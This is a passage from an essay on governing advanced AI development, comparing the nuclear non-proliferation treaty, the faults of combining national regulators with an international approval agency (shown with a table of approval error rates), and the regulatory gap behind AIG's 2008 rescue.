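The nuclear precedent is mixed but encouraging. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it in 2003. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme while they visited the sites it had declared. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs.

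### Inheriting both kinds of failure

A design that combines central and local bodies can also combine their faults. Belfield wants the allied partnership to eventually absorb the remaining projects. If it did, its leaders could seize power, as the leaders of any single project could, and countries outside it would still have reason to race against it. The agency's mistakes would affect every member, yet a developer might still have to satisfy a dozen national regulators. Because the agency's certificate would determine which countries could buy chips, governments and chip companies would have strong reasons to pressure the agency.

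A second layer of approval doesn't automatically add the strengths of both layers. Suppose a national regulator and an international agency each misjudge one model in five, independently:

| Rule | Dangerous models they approve | Useful models they block |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 4% | 36% |
| Either can approve | 36% | 4% |
| The agency repeats the regulator's tests and makes the same mistakes | 20% | 20% |

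Requiring both approvals makes sense for publishing a dangerous model's weights, but not for a tutoring app. In the last row, the agency adds nothing but delay, so a second approval is worth requiring only if the second body makes its own assessment.

Mixed systems can also leave a task unassigned. Before the 2008 financial crisis, state regulators supervised the insurance companies owned by the American group AIG, and a small federal agency for savings banks supervised the group as a whole. Another part of AIG sold contracts that promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. A law passed in 2000 had largely exempted such contracts from federal regulation and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to them. When the losses came, AIG couldn't pay, and the US government committed about $182 billion to rescue it. AIG had many regulators and a strong central government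 above it, but none of them made it set aside enough money to pay out on those contracts.
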